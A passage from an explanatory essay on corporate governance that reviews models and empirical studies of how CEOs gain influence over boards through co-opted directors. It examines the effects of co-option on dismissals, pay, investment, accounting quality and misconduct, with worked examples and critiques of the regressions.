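5. If the board obtains the signal, it decides again whether to keep or replace the CEO.
6. The final results come in, and they are better on average if the person in charge is abler.

A CEO who has survived the third step will keep the job unless the board learns something bad, so the further signal can only hurt the CEO. The CEO also enjoys being in charge, and no contract can make up for losing that. CEOs therefore want directors who are less likely to monitor them closely. Whether they get such directors depends on how able they seem compared with possible successors, so a CEO with mediocre results has little bargaining power.

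The board, for its part, has less reason to look closely at a CEO who has done well. Hermalin (2003), in *Trends in Corporate Governance*, works this out in a closely related model. The board combines its existing estimate of the CEO's ability with the new signal, giving more weight to whichever is more precise:

$$\hat{\mu} = \frac{\tau \mu + s y}{\tau + s}$$

Here $\mu$ is the existing estimate, with precision $\tau$, and $y$ is the signal, with precision $s$. Zero is the ability the board expects of a replacement, so the board dismisses the CEO if the new estimate $\hat{\mu}$ is negative.

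Suppose ability means profit in millions of dollars a year, and the estimate and the signal each have a standard deviation of $10 million. The new estimate is then the average of the two. If the CEO seems no better than a replacement, there is an even chance that the signal will lead to a dismissal, and the signal is worth about $2.8 million to the company by Hermalin's formulas. If the CEO seems $10 million better, the board would dismiss the CEO only if the signal were more than $10 million below the ability expected of a replacement. The chance of that is about 8%, and the signal is worth about $250,000.

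### Why the board gives up seats before salary

An extra dollar of salary costs the company a dollar, however small the raise. Directors lose much less from a small change in the board's make-up because they start from the make-up they think best, much as a short step from the top of a rounded hill loses almost no height.

Some invented numbers show what follows. Suppose a ten-member board moves a share $x$ of its seats away from the mix it prefers. This costs the board $100x^2$ and is worth $40x$ to the CEO, both in millions of dollars. Their joint gain is

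$$40x - 100x^2$$

which is largest where $40 = 200x$, so at $x = 0.2$, or two seats. The CEO gains 8 and the board loses 4. Taken one at a time, the first seat costs the board 1 and the second costs it 3 more, while each is worth 4 to the CEO. A third seat would cost the board another 5, so it would do better to pay the CEO 4 in cash.

If the board never cuts existing pay, a CEO who can insist on gaining 8 gets two seats and no raise. One who can insist on 12 gets two seats and a raise of 4. The second deal costs the board 8 in total, compared with 12 if it had paid everything in salary. Hermalin and Weisbach (2003), in *Boards of Directors as an Endogenously Determined Institution*, list a similar prediction: salary should respond little to past performance when performance has been fairly weak, and more when it has been strong. They knew of no test of this prediction at the time.

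There are two reasons to worry about this bargain more than the directors do. The first is that the starting point is best for the directors, who in these models like profits but find monitoring a burden. Shareholders may have wanted a stricter board from the start. Suppose their ideal board was three seats stricter and their losses follow the same formula. Giving up two more seats leaves the board five seats from that ideal and raises their loss from $100 \times 0.3^2 = 9$ to $100 \times 0.5^2 = 25$. That increase of 16 is twice the CEO's gain.

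The other reason is that the bargain may happen more than once. In the model, a board always regards its current make-up as the best one, and after a concession the board includes the new directors. If the CEO has another good run and asks for two more seats, the new board again sees a cost of only 4. The original board would have put the cost of the two concessions together at $100 \times 0.4^2 = 16$. Repeated bargaining goes beyond the 1998 model, which has only one round, but a board could lose much of its independence this way without any group of directors making a concession that looked large to them.

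### CEOs with more power than their ability justifies

The law professors Lucian Bebchuk and Jesse Fried doubt that boards and CEOs bargain at arm's length. In *Managerial Power and Rent Extraction in the Design of Executive Compensation* (2002), Bebchuk, Fried and Walker argue that executives use their influence over their own pay to extract rents, meaning benefits beyond what they would get in an arm's-length negotiation, and that they want to disguise these rents. In *Executive Compensation as an Agency Problem* (2003), Bebchuk and Fried use the theory to explain practices such as loans to executives, retirement benefits and payments to departing executives.

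Bebchuk and Fried say that executive pay, which economists usually treat as a way to make managers serve shareholders' interests, can also be a sign that managers are serving their own. According to *Pay Without Performance* (2005), a review of their work, they trace executives' power largely to management's control over the nomination of directors. Hermalin and Weisbach also start from the fact that CEOs influence who joins the board, but they think a CEO earns this influence by being better than the likely successors. Bebchuk and Fried think it comes with the position, and that CEOs can keep it long after they stop deserving it.

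Much of the obvious evidence fits both theories. If companies with weak boards pay their CEOs more, the reason could be rent extraction, but Hermalin gives two other explanations. An able CEO may have bargained for both higher pay and lighter supervision, or a board that doesn't intend to monitor much may want a CEO with a proven record, who costs more to hire. Both theories also predict that board independence falls over a CEO's time in office and that CEOs with a good record have greater job security.

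Other evidence could distinguish the two theories. If boards are responding to the CEO's apparent ability, they should monitor less closely after the company has beaten its competitors, but not after a boom that lifted the whole industry. A CEO who wants power for its own sake could use either kind of success to weaken the board. When a powerful CEO dies suddenly, the share price should fall if the CEO's power came from being better than any likely replacement, and rise if the CEO had become a burden that the board would not remove.

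### Ninety years of boards

Testing this requires records that follow the same company through several CEOs. In *CEO-Board Dynamics*, Graham, Kim and Leary (2019) compiled such records from old investment manuals and later databases, covering 87,734 company-years from 1918 to 2011 and more than 16,000 CEOs of companies on two US stock exchanges. They counted directors as independent if they had never been officers of the company and did not share the CEO's surname. This loose definition counts the company's lawyers and bankers as independent, but the old manuals had no information on business ties.

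Earlier researchers had mostly compared different companies, and their results were mixed. Adams and colleagues cite one study in which boards were less independent where the CEO had served longer, and another that found no such pattern. Even a clear pattern across companies does not necessarily mean that a board becomes less independent as its CEO stays on. Graham and colleagues found that companies with longer-serving CEOs had less independent boards between 1996 and 2011, but the link disappeared when they followed each company over time.

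Over the full period, board independence did decline within companies, in the pattern that Hermalin and Weisbach's theory predicts. It fell under CEOs whose first three years were better than the median for their industry, and stayed roughly flat under the others. It did not fall significantly after good years for the industry as a whole. This is the study's best evidence that boards respond to what they think of the CEO's ability. It isn't conclusive, since good results could also make it easier for a CEO to push through candidates the board would otherwise refuse.

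Board independence also rose when an insider took over as CEO, as it should if boards watch new CEOs more closely. A company may change its CEO and its board for the same reason, such as a new strategy, so Graham and colleagues looked separately at 96 insiders who took over because the previous CEO had died or fallen seriously ill. Independence rose by about 1.6 percentage points in these cases, although the estimate is only weakly significant.

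But all these effects are small. The share of independent directors fell by about 0.14 percentage points for each year a CEO stayed. At that rate, a board of ten would take about 70 years to replace one independent director with one who was not independent. Even among CEOs who lasted at least 13 years, the share had fallen by only about 2.4 points by the twelfth year after the appointment, or a quarter of a seat on a board of that size. The board's makeup long before mattered far more. The share of independent directors when a company first appeared in the data explained 38% of the differences between boards ten years later, and 28% after twenty years.

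Some of the timing also doesn't fit the theory. A board should learn most about a CEO in the first few years, yet on average independence hardly changed for the first eight. When a company hired its CEO from outside, independence fell by 2.8 points and then recovered over about six years. The theory would predict a stricter board at first, because the board knows least about an outsider. Graham and colleagues suggest that independence fell because a newcomer needs advice from people who know the company.

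After 2002, as the new exchange rules took effect, the link between a CEO's tenure and board independence was no longer distinguishable from zero. Long-serving CEOs became more likely to also chair the board, so they may have gained influence in another way.

But Graham and colleagues measured independence, not co-option. About a third of directors changed in the year a new CEO arrived, yet independence barely changed because the new directors were so similar in type to those who left. In an ordinary year, the average company gained 0.81 independent directors and lost 0.75. Based on figures from Coles and colleagues, co-option rises with a CEO's tenure more than twenty times as fast as independence fell in the Graham study, although the samples and methods differ.

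So the small decline in independence doesn't show that CEOs gained little influence over their boards. In Hermalin and Weisbach's model, the CEO bargains over who fills empty seats and may ask for a congenial independent director rather than a demanding one. A measure of independence would miss this. A measure of co-option would count the new director, but co-option also rises with the CEO's tenure even without bargaining. A fairer test of the theory would be whether co-option rises faster than usual after a company outperforms its competitors, but not after an industry boom.

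### When a powerful CEO dies

A CEO's departure normally reveals something about the company, which makes the share-price reaction hard to interpret. Deaths and serious illness partly avoid this problem. Graham and colleagues found 336 cases between 1950 and 2011 in which a CEO died or left for health reasons, and measured how the company's shares did relative to the market from two days before the announcement to two days after. They counted a CEO as powerful if he or she had served unusually long, also chaired the board, or had founded the company, and they tested each criterion separately.

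Shares did about 3 percentage points better when departing CEOs were powerful than when they were not. The departure of a less powerful CEO had no clear effect on the share price. The results were similar for the 151 sudden deaths, except that the difference for CEOs who chaired the board was smaller and no longer statistically significant.

This counts against the simplest version of Hermalin and Weisbach's theory. If these CEOs had gained their power by being better than any potential replacement, investors should have been sorry to lose them. Instead, investors seem to have expected the companies to do better under someone else, or at least to pay less for management. Boards acting for shareholders would presumably have replaced these CEOs earlier.

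Graham and colleagues point out that a bargain that was sensible at the start could produce the same reaction. A company might promise a young CEO generous pay and a secure job later in return for good work now. By the time the CEO is old, the company has had the good work and still owes the reward, so the CEO's death cancels part of the debt. Shareholders then gain even though the original promise was in their interest.

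Other researchers' results are less uniform. Graham and colleagues cite a 2010 study by Jesus Salas, which found that share prices rose significantly after the deaths of older, long-serving and founding CEOs only if the company had been doing badly. They also cite work from 2017 that found large gains after the sudden deaths of old CEOs but, on average, losses after founders' sudden deaths. So a CEO's power may become a problem mainly when the CEO is no longer doing well and the board still doesn't act.

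The two theories may describe different stages of a CEO's tenure. Hermalin's version of the model assumes that a CEO's ability never changes, but someone who was right for a company in 1985 may be wrong for it in 2000. A CEO could earn a weaker board through real success, as Hermalin and Weisbach suppose, and still have it after the success ends, when Bebchuk and Fried's description fits. Graham and colleagues draw a similar conclusion about the careers of powerful CEOs. They also found that the risk of losing the job was only a little more than half as sensitive to share returns for CEOs with more than nine years in office as it was for other CEOs.

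### An estimate of the board's bargaining power

Celentano (2020), in *How do Independent Boards Affect Shareholder Value*, directly estimated how much power boards and CEOs each have. The study extended Hermalin and Weisbach's model to cover many years, then looked for the settings that made simulated companies most like 2,181 real US companies between 1998 and 2014. In the version that fitted best, the board got only 5.9% of the value that the board and CEO gain by staying together instead of parting, and the CEO got the rest.

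Celentano then simulated boards with half the bargaining power. They gave up less of their independence and monitored far more, because they kept more of the benefit. CEOs' average career earnings fell by 44%, and shareholder value rose by about 10%. Requiring at least five of nine directors to be independent, with no more than nine years on the board, raised shareholder value by only 0.8%.

These figures come from a draft, and the way Celentano classifies directors is a serious problem for studying co-option. Independent directors count as dependent once they have served more than nine years. But a director with ten years' service under a CEO who has served six joined before the CEO, and so is not co-opted. The rule also makes boards look weaker as time passes. In Celentano's data, dependent directors made up 48% of the board during a CEO's first three years and 57% after ten, but some of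 that increase must come from directors passing the nine-year mark, which involves no bargaining.

The estimate is therefore too uncertain to establish the size of the effect. Even an exact figure would not settle the dispute between the two theories. A board may get only 5.9% because its CEO is very hard to replace, or because the CEO helped choose the directors who negotiate for it.

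## Do co-opted boards fire CEOs less readily and pay them more?

If CEOs gain influence over their boards, whether by bargaining or simply by holding the job, the boards' decisions about them should show it. Outsiders can observe two of these decisions, because listed companies must announce a CEO's departure and disclose the CEO's pay. Coles and colleagues examined both at their S&P 1500 companies. They expected co-opted boards to react less to poor results when deciding whether to keep the CEO, to pay the CEO more, and to tie the CEO's wealth less closely to the share price. The results mostly fit these predictions, but the dismissal result is easy to misread.

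### Forced exits and share returns

Press reports often describe even forced departures as voluntary, so Coles and colleagues instead counted any CEO departure before age 60 as forced. By this rule, 2.5% of company-years had a forced exit, or roughly 470 in all. Two other studies they cite found rates of 1.9% and 3.0%, so the total is plausible. The rule can still misclassify individual cases, since it includes a CEO who leaves at 52 for a better job and misses one whom the board dismisses at 61.

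Coles and colleagues measured performance as the company's share return over the previous year, including dividends, minus the return on the whole market. They used a logistic regression, which estimates how the chance of an event varies with several factors at once, to relate forced exits to this return, co-option, and the product of the two. Including the product lets the link between returns and forced exits vary with co-option. They also controlled for board independence, company size, the CEO's tenure and shareholding, and other features of the board. They included firm fixed effects, so they compared each company only with itself in other years.

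At average co-option, the measure of turnover-performance sensitivity was −1.33. When the return was one percentage point higher, the CEO's chance of being forced out was about 1.3% lower in relative terms, for example 2.47% instead of 2.50%. With co-option one standard deviation above average, the figure was −0.48, almost two-thirds weaker. On a fully co-opted board it was −0.09, so returns were barely related to forced exit.

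The directors' joining dates predicted how closely CEO exits followed returns. Board independence and the CEO's formal involvement in choosing directors, the two features regulators had concentrated on, made no significant difference.

### Less responsive, but not fewer exits

A common way to summarise this result is that co-opted boards protect CEOs from dismissal after bad years. The regression doesn't show that. Its three main terms are

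$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \ldots - 2.153\,R + 3.817\,C + 2.021\,(C \times R)$$

where $p$ is the chance of a forced exit, $C$ is co-option and $R$ is the return relative to the market, so that −0.5 means 50 percentage points below it. The left-hand side is the log-odds, the logarithm of the chance that the CEO goes divided by the chance that the CEO stays.

Summaries report only the coefficient on the product of co-option and returns, 2.021. When co-option is 1, it almost cancels the coefficient on returns, −2.153, so returns hardly matter on a fully co-opted board. But co-option also has a large positive coefficient of its own, 3.817, so more co-option is associated with more forced exits at any given level of performance.

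Take a year in which the shares do 50 points worse than the market. With no co-opted directors, the three terms add

$$-2.153 \times (-0.5) = 1.08$$

to the log-odds of a forced exit. With a fully co-opted board they add

$$1.08 + 3.817 + 2.021 \times (-0.5) = 3.88$$

The difference is 2.81, which multiplies the odds of a forced exit by about 17. By these estimates, a forced exit after a very bad year is therefore far more likely under the fully co-opted board. The two boards would be equally likely to force out their CEO only if the shares did 189 percentage points worse than the market. Since a share can't lose more than 100% of its value, the market would have to rise by at least 89% in the same year.

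The table converts the published coefficients into percentages to make the pattern easier to see. It assumes a 1% chance of a forced exit when no director is co-opted and the company's stock return matches the market's. The 1% is invented, and the other figures are calculated from it and the coefficients.

| Co-option | Chance when shares match the market | Chance when shares do 50 points worse | Increase in percentage points | Second chance divided by first |
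|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 2.9% | 1.9 | 2.9 |
| 0.5 | 6.4% | 10.8% | 4.4 | 1.7 |
| 1 | 31.5% | 32.9% | 1.4 | 1.05 |

A bad year nearly triples the chance of a forced exit on the board with no co-opted directors and barely changes it on the most co-opted board. Coles and colleagues measure sensitivity in this relative sense, and by that measure it falls steadily as co-option rises. In percentage points, though, a bad year raises the chance of a forced exit more on the half-co-opted board than on the board with no co-opted directors. The estimates therefore support the conclusion that forced exits are less related to share returns where co-option is high, but not that a CEO with a co-opted board is safer after a bad year.

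### Why the estimate might look like this

It is implausible that a third of CEOs with fully co-opted boards would lose their jobs every year. The coefficient on co-option could be misleading for at least three reasons.

Firm fixed effects drop every company that never had a forced exit from the regression, because the outcome is the same in all of its years. Only 2,152 company-years remained, about 11% of the full sample, so the results provide little evidence about boards that never forced out a CEO.

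Another is that co-option resets to a low level whenever a new CEO arrives. Suppose a company has ten years of records, beginning with a new CEO, and one forced exit in a year picked at random. Under each CEO, co-option starts at 0.1 and rises by 0.1 a year. Averaged over all ten exit years, co-option is 0.55 in the year of the exit and about 0.37 in the other years. Co-option would appear to predict the exit even though the timing was random, because an exit always comes at the end of a CEO's tenure, when co-option is highest.

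Coles and colleagues controlled for CEO tenure, which should remove some of this effect. But they used a linear control, and co-option can't keep rising linearly with tenure because it can't exceed 1. They also ran the regressions with industry fixed effects, which brought back the companies that had never had a forced exit, and reported very similar results on this much larger sample. This gives some reassurance about the choice of companies, but they did not print the coefficients, so it is unclear whether the one on co-option stayed as large.

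The third reason is the age rule, which could also affect the main finding. Under this rule, a CEO who took the job at 42 and retires rich at 58 counts as forced out. By then most of the board will have joined under that CEO, and the retirement may have nothing to do with the share price. Such retirements would make forced exits look more common at firms with co-opted boards and less related to performance.

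Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that real dismissals have a sensitivity of −1.5 on every board and voluntary exits have none. If dismissals make up 90% of exits before age 60 on boards with little co-option but only 40% on heavily co-opted boards, the measured sensitivities will be −1.35 and −0.6. Sensitivity would appear to be less than half as strong on the heavily co-opted boards, even though all the boards were equally strict.

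The results for tenure-weighted co-option support this. Sensitivity at the maximum is +0.21, which would mean that exits were slightly more common after good years. Boards don't dismiss CEOs for good results, so some of these exits were probably voluntary, though the figure could be noise.

The best check is to compare CEOs who have served equally long, which residual co-option is meant to do. With this measure, the product term fell from 2.021 to 1.558 and was significant only at the 10% level. When Coles and colleagues also let the effect of returns vary with the CEO's shareholding, board size and other governance features, the term was no longer significant (p = 0.195). The result was more robust with the tenure-weighted version of the residual. But when they replaced co-option with CEO tenure, tenure had a similar effect on the sensitivity of dismissals to returns. Co-option may well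 matter for dismissal, but these data don't clearly separate its effect from that of time in office.

Khanna and colleagues found that CEOs with appointment ties were more likely to keep their jobs after a fraud. This is more direct evidence of protection, because few people would mistake a firing over fraud for an ordinary retirement. But the finding concerns a small group of companies and doesn't show how boards treat an honest CEO who performs badly.

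### How much more do co-opted boards pay?

Pay allows a larger test than firings because boards set it every year. Coles and colleagues used 12,036 company-years, leaving out years in which the CEO changed and CEOs with less than a year in the job. They measured total pay for the year, including salary, bonus, shares and options. The average was $4.9 million and the median was $2.9 million, because a few CEOs earned far more than the rest.

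They worked with the logarithm of pay, so that the extreme cases would count for less, and again compared each company with itself. The coefficient on co-option was 0.223. Coles and colleagues describe this as a 22.3% increase in pay from zero to full co-option, but a difference in logarithms has to be converted:

$$e^{0.223} - 1 \approx 0.25$$

The increase is therefore about 25%. A more typical difference in co-option, one standard deviation, is associated with about 7% more pay. Coles and colleagues estimate this at $345,000 a year for average pay. For median pay, it would be about $200,000.

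The pay result is easier to separate from CEO tenure than the dismissal result. Residual co-option gave almost the same coefficient, 0.227, and CEO tenure alone had no effect on pay. With tenure-weighted co-option, the estimate was smaller (0.133) and only weakly significant. Directors' inexperience doesn't seem to explain the result either. Boards whose directors had served longer paid less, but controlling for average service did not change the link with co-option much.

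A CEO whose wealth depends heavily on the share price bears more risk and can reasonably ask for more money, so higher pay is not necessarily excessive. Coles and colleagues therefore measured pay-performance sensitivity, the change in the CEO's wealth when the share price changes by 1%. The average was $789,000 and the median $250,000.

There was no sign that CEOs with co-opted boards bore more share-price risk. Their sensitivity to the share price was about $296,000 lower with a fully co-opted board than with no co-opted directors, or 38% of the average, but the estimate was not quite significant (p = 0.107). The estimate using tenure-weighted co-option was significant only at the 10% level. The safest reading is that pay rose with co-option while exposure to the share price did not.

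Even a clear fall in pay-performance sensitivity wouldn't by itself show that a board is weak. Boards with more independent directors also had significantly lower sensitivity, and Coles and colleagues suggest that such boards need incentives less because they supervise more closely.

Two innocent explanations for the higher pay remain. An able CEO may have earned both the money and a more congenial board, as Hermalin's model allows. Or, if CEOs with co-opted boards really do face a higher chance of being forced out, as the dismissal results suggest, some of their extra pay may compensate them for that risk. The second explanation fails if most of those early exits were voluntary.

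### Two kinds of independent director

Independent directors make up most of the average board, so it matters whether the results come from them or from the CEO's subordinates and business contacts. Coles and colleagues repeated their regressions for three groups of directors. The pay figures in the table show the change when a group's share of the board rises from zero to 100%.

| Group | Link between poor returns and forced exits | Change in log pay | Change in pay-performance sensitivity |
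|---|---|---|---|
| Co-opted independent directors | Weaker | +0.262 | −$500,000 |
| Co-opted directors who are not independent | Weaker | +0.130 (not significant) | +$351,000 (not significant) |
| Non-co-opted independent directors | Stronger | −0.210 | +$359,000 (weakly significant) |

The two groups of independent directors differ on every measure, although stock exchange rules treat them alike. If a ten-member board replaces one non-co-opted independent director with a co-opted one, the share of independent directors stays the same, but the first row implies that the CEO's pay will be about 2.7% higher, or some $130,000 at average pay. This probably helps explain why researchers have found so little connection between board independence and how boards behave, because if the two groups have opposite effects, a measure that combines them will show very little.

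The regression behind the first row holds total independence constant, so each additional co-opted independent director has to replace a non-co-opted one. The last row is largely the same comparison in reverse, so it shouldn't count as a second confirmation.

Coles and colleagues conclude that independence no longer matters for monitoring once a director is co-opted, and that independent directors account for the overall results. The evidence for these conclusions is thinner. Co-opted directors who were not independent held few seats, so their effect is hard to measure. The pay estimate for these directors, 0.130, is too imprecise to rule out either zero or the 0.262 found for co-opted independent directors.

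In these estimates, boards with a larger share of non-co-opted independent directors had far fewer forced CEO exits, even after a year in which the company's stock trailed the market by 50 percentage points. These boards look stricter only in that exits followed returns more closely. Forced exits may be rarer partly because directors who joined before the CEO are most numerous just after the CEO arrives, when many boards would want to give a newcomer time.

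### Pay in the early 1980s

The link between appointments and pay is older than the term "co-opted board" in its present use. Core, Holthausen and Larcker (1999), in *Corporate governance, chief executive officer compensation, and firm performance*, studied 205 large US companies between 1982 and 1984, using confidential pay data from a consulting firm. Like Coles and colleagues, they assumed that the CEO had appointed any outside director who joined after the CEO took office. (Outside directors here are all those who had never worked for the company and were not related to its managers, so the group includes gray directors.)

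Each additional percentage point of the board made up of directors appointed under the sitting CEO was associated with $4,137 more in total CEO pay. One seat on the median board of 13 is 7.7 percentage points, which corresponds to about $32,000, or 4% of the median CEO's pay of $800,000. About two-thirds of the increase came in long-term awards such as share options. Core and colleagues note that shareholders could not easily value these awards from company disclosures at the time, which would have made them a convenient way to pay a CEO more without attracting attention.

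Core and colleagues also estimated the relationship in logarithms. Their coefficient was 0.0044 per percentage point, or 0.44 over the whole range from zero to 100%, well above the 0.262 that Coles and colleagues found for co-opted independent directors. The two studies used different periods and samples. Core and colleagues also compared different companies with one another and did not control for how long the CEO had served. Their estimate will be too high if companies that keep their CEOs for a long time also pay well for other reasons, so the later, smaller figure is the better guide.

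Riskier pay may account for part of the increase too. CEOs who had appointed more of the outside directors received a larger share of their pay in bonuses and long-term awards, whose value is uncertain. When Core and colleagues held that share constant, the estimated increase fell from $4,137 to $1,558 but remained statistically significant. They were reluctant to treat the pay mix as an innocent explanation, because a weak board might choose it for the same reasons it chooses high total pay.

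The study is unusual in testing whether companies that paid their CEOs more performed better. If a large pay package buys a better CEO, the company should afterwards do at least as well as others, but it may do worse if the package reflects a weak board. Core and colleagues estimated how much of each CEO's pay was associated with features of the board and of share ownership, after allowing for the company's size, industry, results and risk. They called this part predicted excess compensation and compared it with the company's later performance.

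Where the predicted excess was higher by 40% of total pay, roughly one standard deviation, return on assets was 1.4 percentage points lower in the following year and about one point a year lower over five years. These differences are substantial, since the average return on assets was around 10%. Share returns were about five points lower in the first year and 1.8 points a year lower over five years. When Core and colleagues averaged the data for each company, the five-year result held for return on assets but not for share returns.

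This counts against the view that these boards were simply paying for talent. It doesn't show that co-opted directors were responsible, because the predicted excess is based on twelve features, including board size, directors' ages and whether there was a large outside shareholder. A company could have a high predicted excess with hardly any co-opted directors.

### Choosing the measure after the results are in

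A board can also help a CEO by changing what it rewards. Suppose a bonus depends equally on profit growth and share returns. Profits grow by 20% and the shares lose 10%, so the average is 5%. If the board decides afterwards to give profits a weight of 80%, the weighted average rises to 14%. The company can still say it pays for performance, and the CEO's total pay may not look unusual compared with pay at other companies.

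Morse, Nanda and Seru (2010), in *Are Incentive Contracts Rigged by Powerful CEOs?*, argue that powerful CEOs get their boards to put more weight on whichever performance measure has turned out better. In their model, CEOs can do this because they know more than shareholders do and because outsiders can't easily check the contracts. According to Coles and colleagues, the study measured power by whether the CEO was also chairman and president, whether insiders dominated the board, and what proportion of directors had joined during the CEO's tenure. The last is close to co-option, and all three were associated with more weight on the better measure.

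*Incentive Contracts are not Rigged by Powerful CEOs* (Wan, 2014) disputed the result. Wan points out that almost all companies change their incentive contracts afterwards, whether or not the CEO is powerful. They can have good reasons to do so, such as a measure that no longer reflects what the CEO can control. The original regression included the change in weights multiplied by the CEO's power, but no term for the average change across all companies. If every board added $100,000 to the bonus in this way, the regression could account for the money only through the term that includes power, so it would attribute to powerful CEOs an increase that every CEO received.

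Morse and colleagues (2014) replied in *Compensation Rigging by Powerful CEOs* that sensible contract changes can't explain the loss of company value they had found where boards switched performance measures. This is a fair point against the most innocent explanation, but the loss doesn't prove rigging, because a company in decline may both lose value and have more reason to rewrite its targets. Even if powerful CEOs do rig their bonuses, it is hard to tell how much co-opted directors contribute from a measure of power with three components.

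The product of two factors can't be interpreted without both factors, and Wan objects that Morse and colleagues left one out. Coles and colleagues avoid this problem because they included co-option on its own in their dismissal regression, but anyone who quotes their coefficient of 2.021 without the one of 3.817 reintroduces it.

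## What do co-opted boards do to investment, accounts, misconduct and innovation?

If co-opted boards supervise less closely, the effects should extend beyond the CEO's dismissal and pay to how much the company spends on new projects, whether its accounts are accurate and whether it obeys the law. Most published results on these outcomes are unfavourable to co-opted boards, but results are mixed on whether such boards harm research and innovation.

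### Capital spending and acquisitions

Running a bigger company usually brings a CEO higher pay and more prestige, so a CEO may want to expand even when shareholders would be better off getting the money back. Coles and colleagues therefore expected companies to invest more as their boards became more co-opted. Across 16,041 company-years, they measured capital spending, on things like buildings and machinery, as a share of company assets. A fully co-opted board was associated with extra spending of 0.5% of assets a year compared with a board with no co-opted directors, or about 10% of average capital spending. For a company with $1 billion in assets, that is about $5 million on top of a normal $50 million or so. A one-standard-deviation increase in co-option was associated with about 3% more spending, or $1.6 million for the same company.

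A company tends to invest more as its board becomes more co-opted, but companies with highly co-opted boards don't clearly invest more than their competitors. Coles and colleagues found the link when they compared each company with itself in other years. It was no longer significant when they used industry fixed effects, which compare companies with others in the same industry.

This has at least two possible explanations. Companies with few opportunities to grow may keep their CEOs longer, which would hide a real effect in comparisons between companies and make the within-company estimate the better one. Or the pattern may be due to timing. Boards often bring in a new CEO when the company is in trouble, and the new CEO cuts spending when co-option is at its lowest. Spending then recovers as new directors join, even if they didn't cause the recovery. Coles and colleagues controlled for the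 CEO's tenure, share returns and cash flow, which should remove some of this timing effect but perhaps not all.

The results for different kinds of director are also slightly at odds with the theory. In the pay regressions, independent co-opted directors seemed to matter most. For investment, the coefficient was twice as large for co-opted directors who were not independent (0.010, compared with 0.005), but both estimates are too imprecise to establish that the two groups differ.

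Even a reliable increase in spending would not show that shareholders are worse off, as Coles and colleagues acknowledge. Some CEOs are too cautious, and a friendly board might encourage them to invest more. To tell whether shareholders lose, one has to know whether the extra projects were good investments.

*CEO Investment Cycles* (Pan, Wang and Weisbach, 2016) examined both the amount and the quality of investment. It found that companies dispose of fewer assets and invest more as a CEO's tenure goes on, so growth in assets and employment follows a cycle linked to the CEO's time in office. The swing in the investment rate was of the same order of magnitude as the differences produced by business cycles or a shortage of finance.

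Coles and colleagues cite a 2013 draft that measured the quality of acquisitions by how the share price moved when a company announced one. They report that the reaction became less favourable over a CEO's tenure, and that the decline was related to the CEO's control of the board, measured in much the same way as co-option. This is better evidence of overinvestment than the spending figures alone. If long-serving CEOs spent more because they had more good opportunities, investors should have welcomed their later acquisitions at least as much as those made earlier in their tenure.

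Acquisitions are only one kind of investment, though, and a CEO may buy the best targets first. Pan and colleagues also became more cautious. In the draft's abstract, they wrote that "the CEO overinvests when he gains more control over his board", but in the published version they write that their tests "generally support" an explanation based on CEOs pursuing their own interests. Coles and colleagues found no link between capital spending and CEO tenure when they left co-option out, whereas Pan and colleagues found that investment rises with tenure. These results may differ because Pan and colleagues also considered disposals and growth in assets and employment.

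### Accounts and penalties

A company's audit committee oversees its accounts and its outside auditor. *The Monitoring Effectiveness of Co-opted Audit Committees* (Cassell, Myers and colleagues, 2018) measured the proportion of committee members who joined the board after the current CEO was appointed. Companies with a higher proportion had more misstatements in their accounts and larger discretionary accruals.

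Accruals are the difference between a company's reported profit and the cash it takes in. A sale on credit, for example, adds to profit before the customer pays. Discretionary accruals are the part the company's ordinary business doesn't seem to explain, so large ones may mean managers are adjusting the profit figure to suit themselves. Cassell and colleagues used their absolute size, which treats overstated and understated profits alike.

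This test is well aimed because it covers the directors who are directly responsible for the accounts. Exchange rules also require all of them to be independent, so any difference between committees after the rules took effect must come from something other than formal independence. Khanna and colleagues found that an independent audit committee helped offset the effect of appointment ties on fraud. Cassell and colleagues' results suggest that such a committee offers less protection if its members are co-opted. The link seems to have been weaker where the committee's chair was an accounting expert, so part of the problem may be that some directors can't follow the accounts well enough to challenge them.

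Both measures have drawbacks. Accruals can look abnormal without manipulation because a business is growing fast or changing. Misstatements enter the data only once someone discovers them, and a lax committee is presumably slower to do so, so the real difference could be larger than the observed one. *Between the lines*, by Shakri, Chung and Ryu, similarly reports that accounting controversies were more frequent at US companies with more co-opted directors.

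Zaman and colleagues studied a much wider range of wrongdoing, using 2001 to 2015 data on US companies from Violation Tracker, a database of penalties that the research group Good Jobs First compiles. An increase of one standard deviation in co-option was associated with 4.3% more misconduct, equivalent to about $323,000 in fines. One standard deviation is about three seats on a board of ten, based on the spread that Coles and colleagues found, so this is a fairly small effect for a large change in the board. The 4.3% and $323,000 figures imply average fines of around $7.5 million, and a few huge penalties probably account for much of that.

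The link was stronger for environmental and workplace violations than for other kinds. Zaman and colleagues suggest that environmental breaches do less lasting damage to a company's reputation and that regulators punish workplace violations more lightly. They also found that co-opted directors attended fewer board meetings, proposed fewer agenda items and were paid more than is normal for their industry. High pay might make a director reluctant to upset the CEO. But a director who keeps missing meetings may be failing to supervise for lack of time or interest rather than out of loyalty to the CEO.

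The main weakness of the penalty data is that a regulator may fine a company years after the offence, when it has a different CEO and many different directors. Like the fraud data, the penalty data also leave out undetected offences.

### Rules that could cost the CEO money or the job

A clawback provision lets a company reclaim pay from its executives, typically after it has had to correct its accounts. Huang, Lim and Ng (2019), in *Not clawing the hand that feeds you*, studied these provisions when they were voluntary and found that co-opted boards were less likely to adopt them. The link was stronger if at least one co-opted director sat on the committee that set executives' pay. It was also stronger if the company had corrected its accounts before, which made it more likely to need the provision. One would expect both patterns if the directors were protecting executives.

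Huang and colleagues' sample of 2,900 company-years from 2007 to 2013 included only companies that adopted a clawback during that period. The study therefore shows that companies adopted clawbacks later when their boards were more co-opted, but it provides little evidence about companies that never adopted one. Part of the link may also arise because a new CEO's contract is a convenient occasion to add a clawback, and co-option is lowest when the CEO is new. The study controlled for CEO tenure, which should remove part of this effect.

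The delay may not have cost shareholders much. Huang and colleagues cite research finding that, of 242 companies that had a clawback and then corrected their accounts, only three recovered any pay. Other work they cite found that just 5% of clawback policies required directors to recover excess pay whether or not there had been misconduct. A board that adopts a clawback may therefore remain almost as free to be lenient as before. This makes the reluctance of co-opted boards a little more revealing, because they seem not to have wanted even a weak rule.

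Boards can also restrict when executives and directors trade the company's shares. Rahman, Malik and colleagues (2021), in *Do co-opted boards increase insider profitability?*, found that co-opted boards were less likely to impose such restrictions. They examined 20,720 purchases by insiders (executives, directors and large shareholders) at 1,351 US companies between 1996 and 2014. When co-option was one standard deviation higher, insiders' returns over the six months after a purchase were about 32% higher than usual. For example, if insiders normally beat the market by 10%, they would beat it by about 13%.

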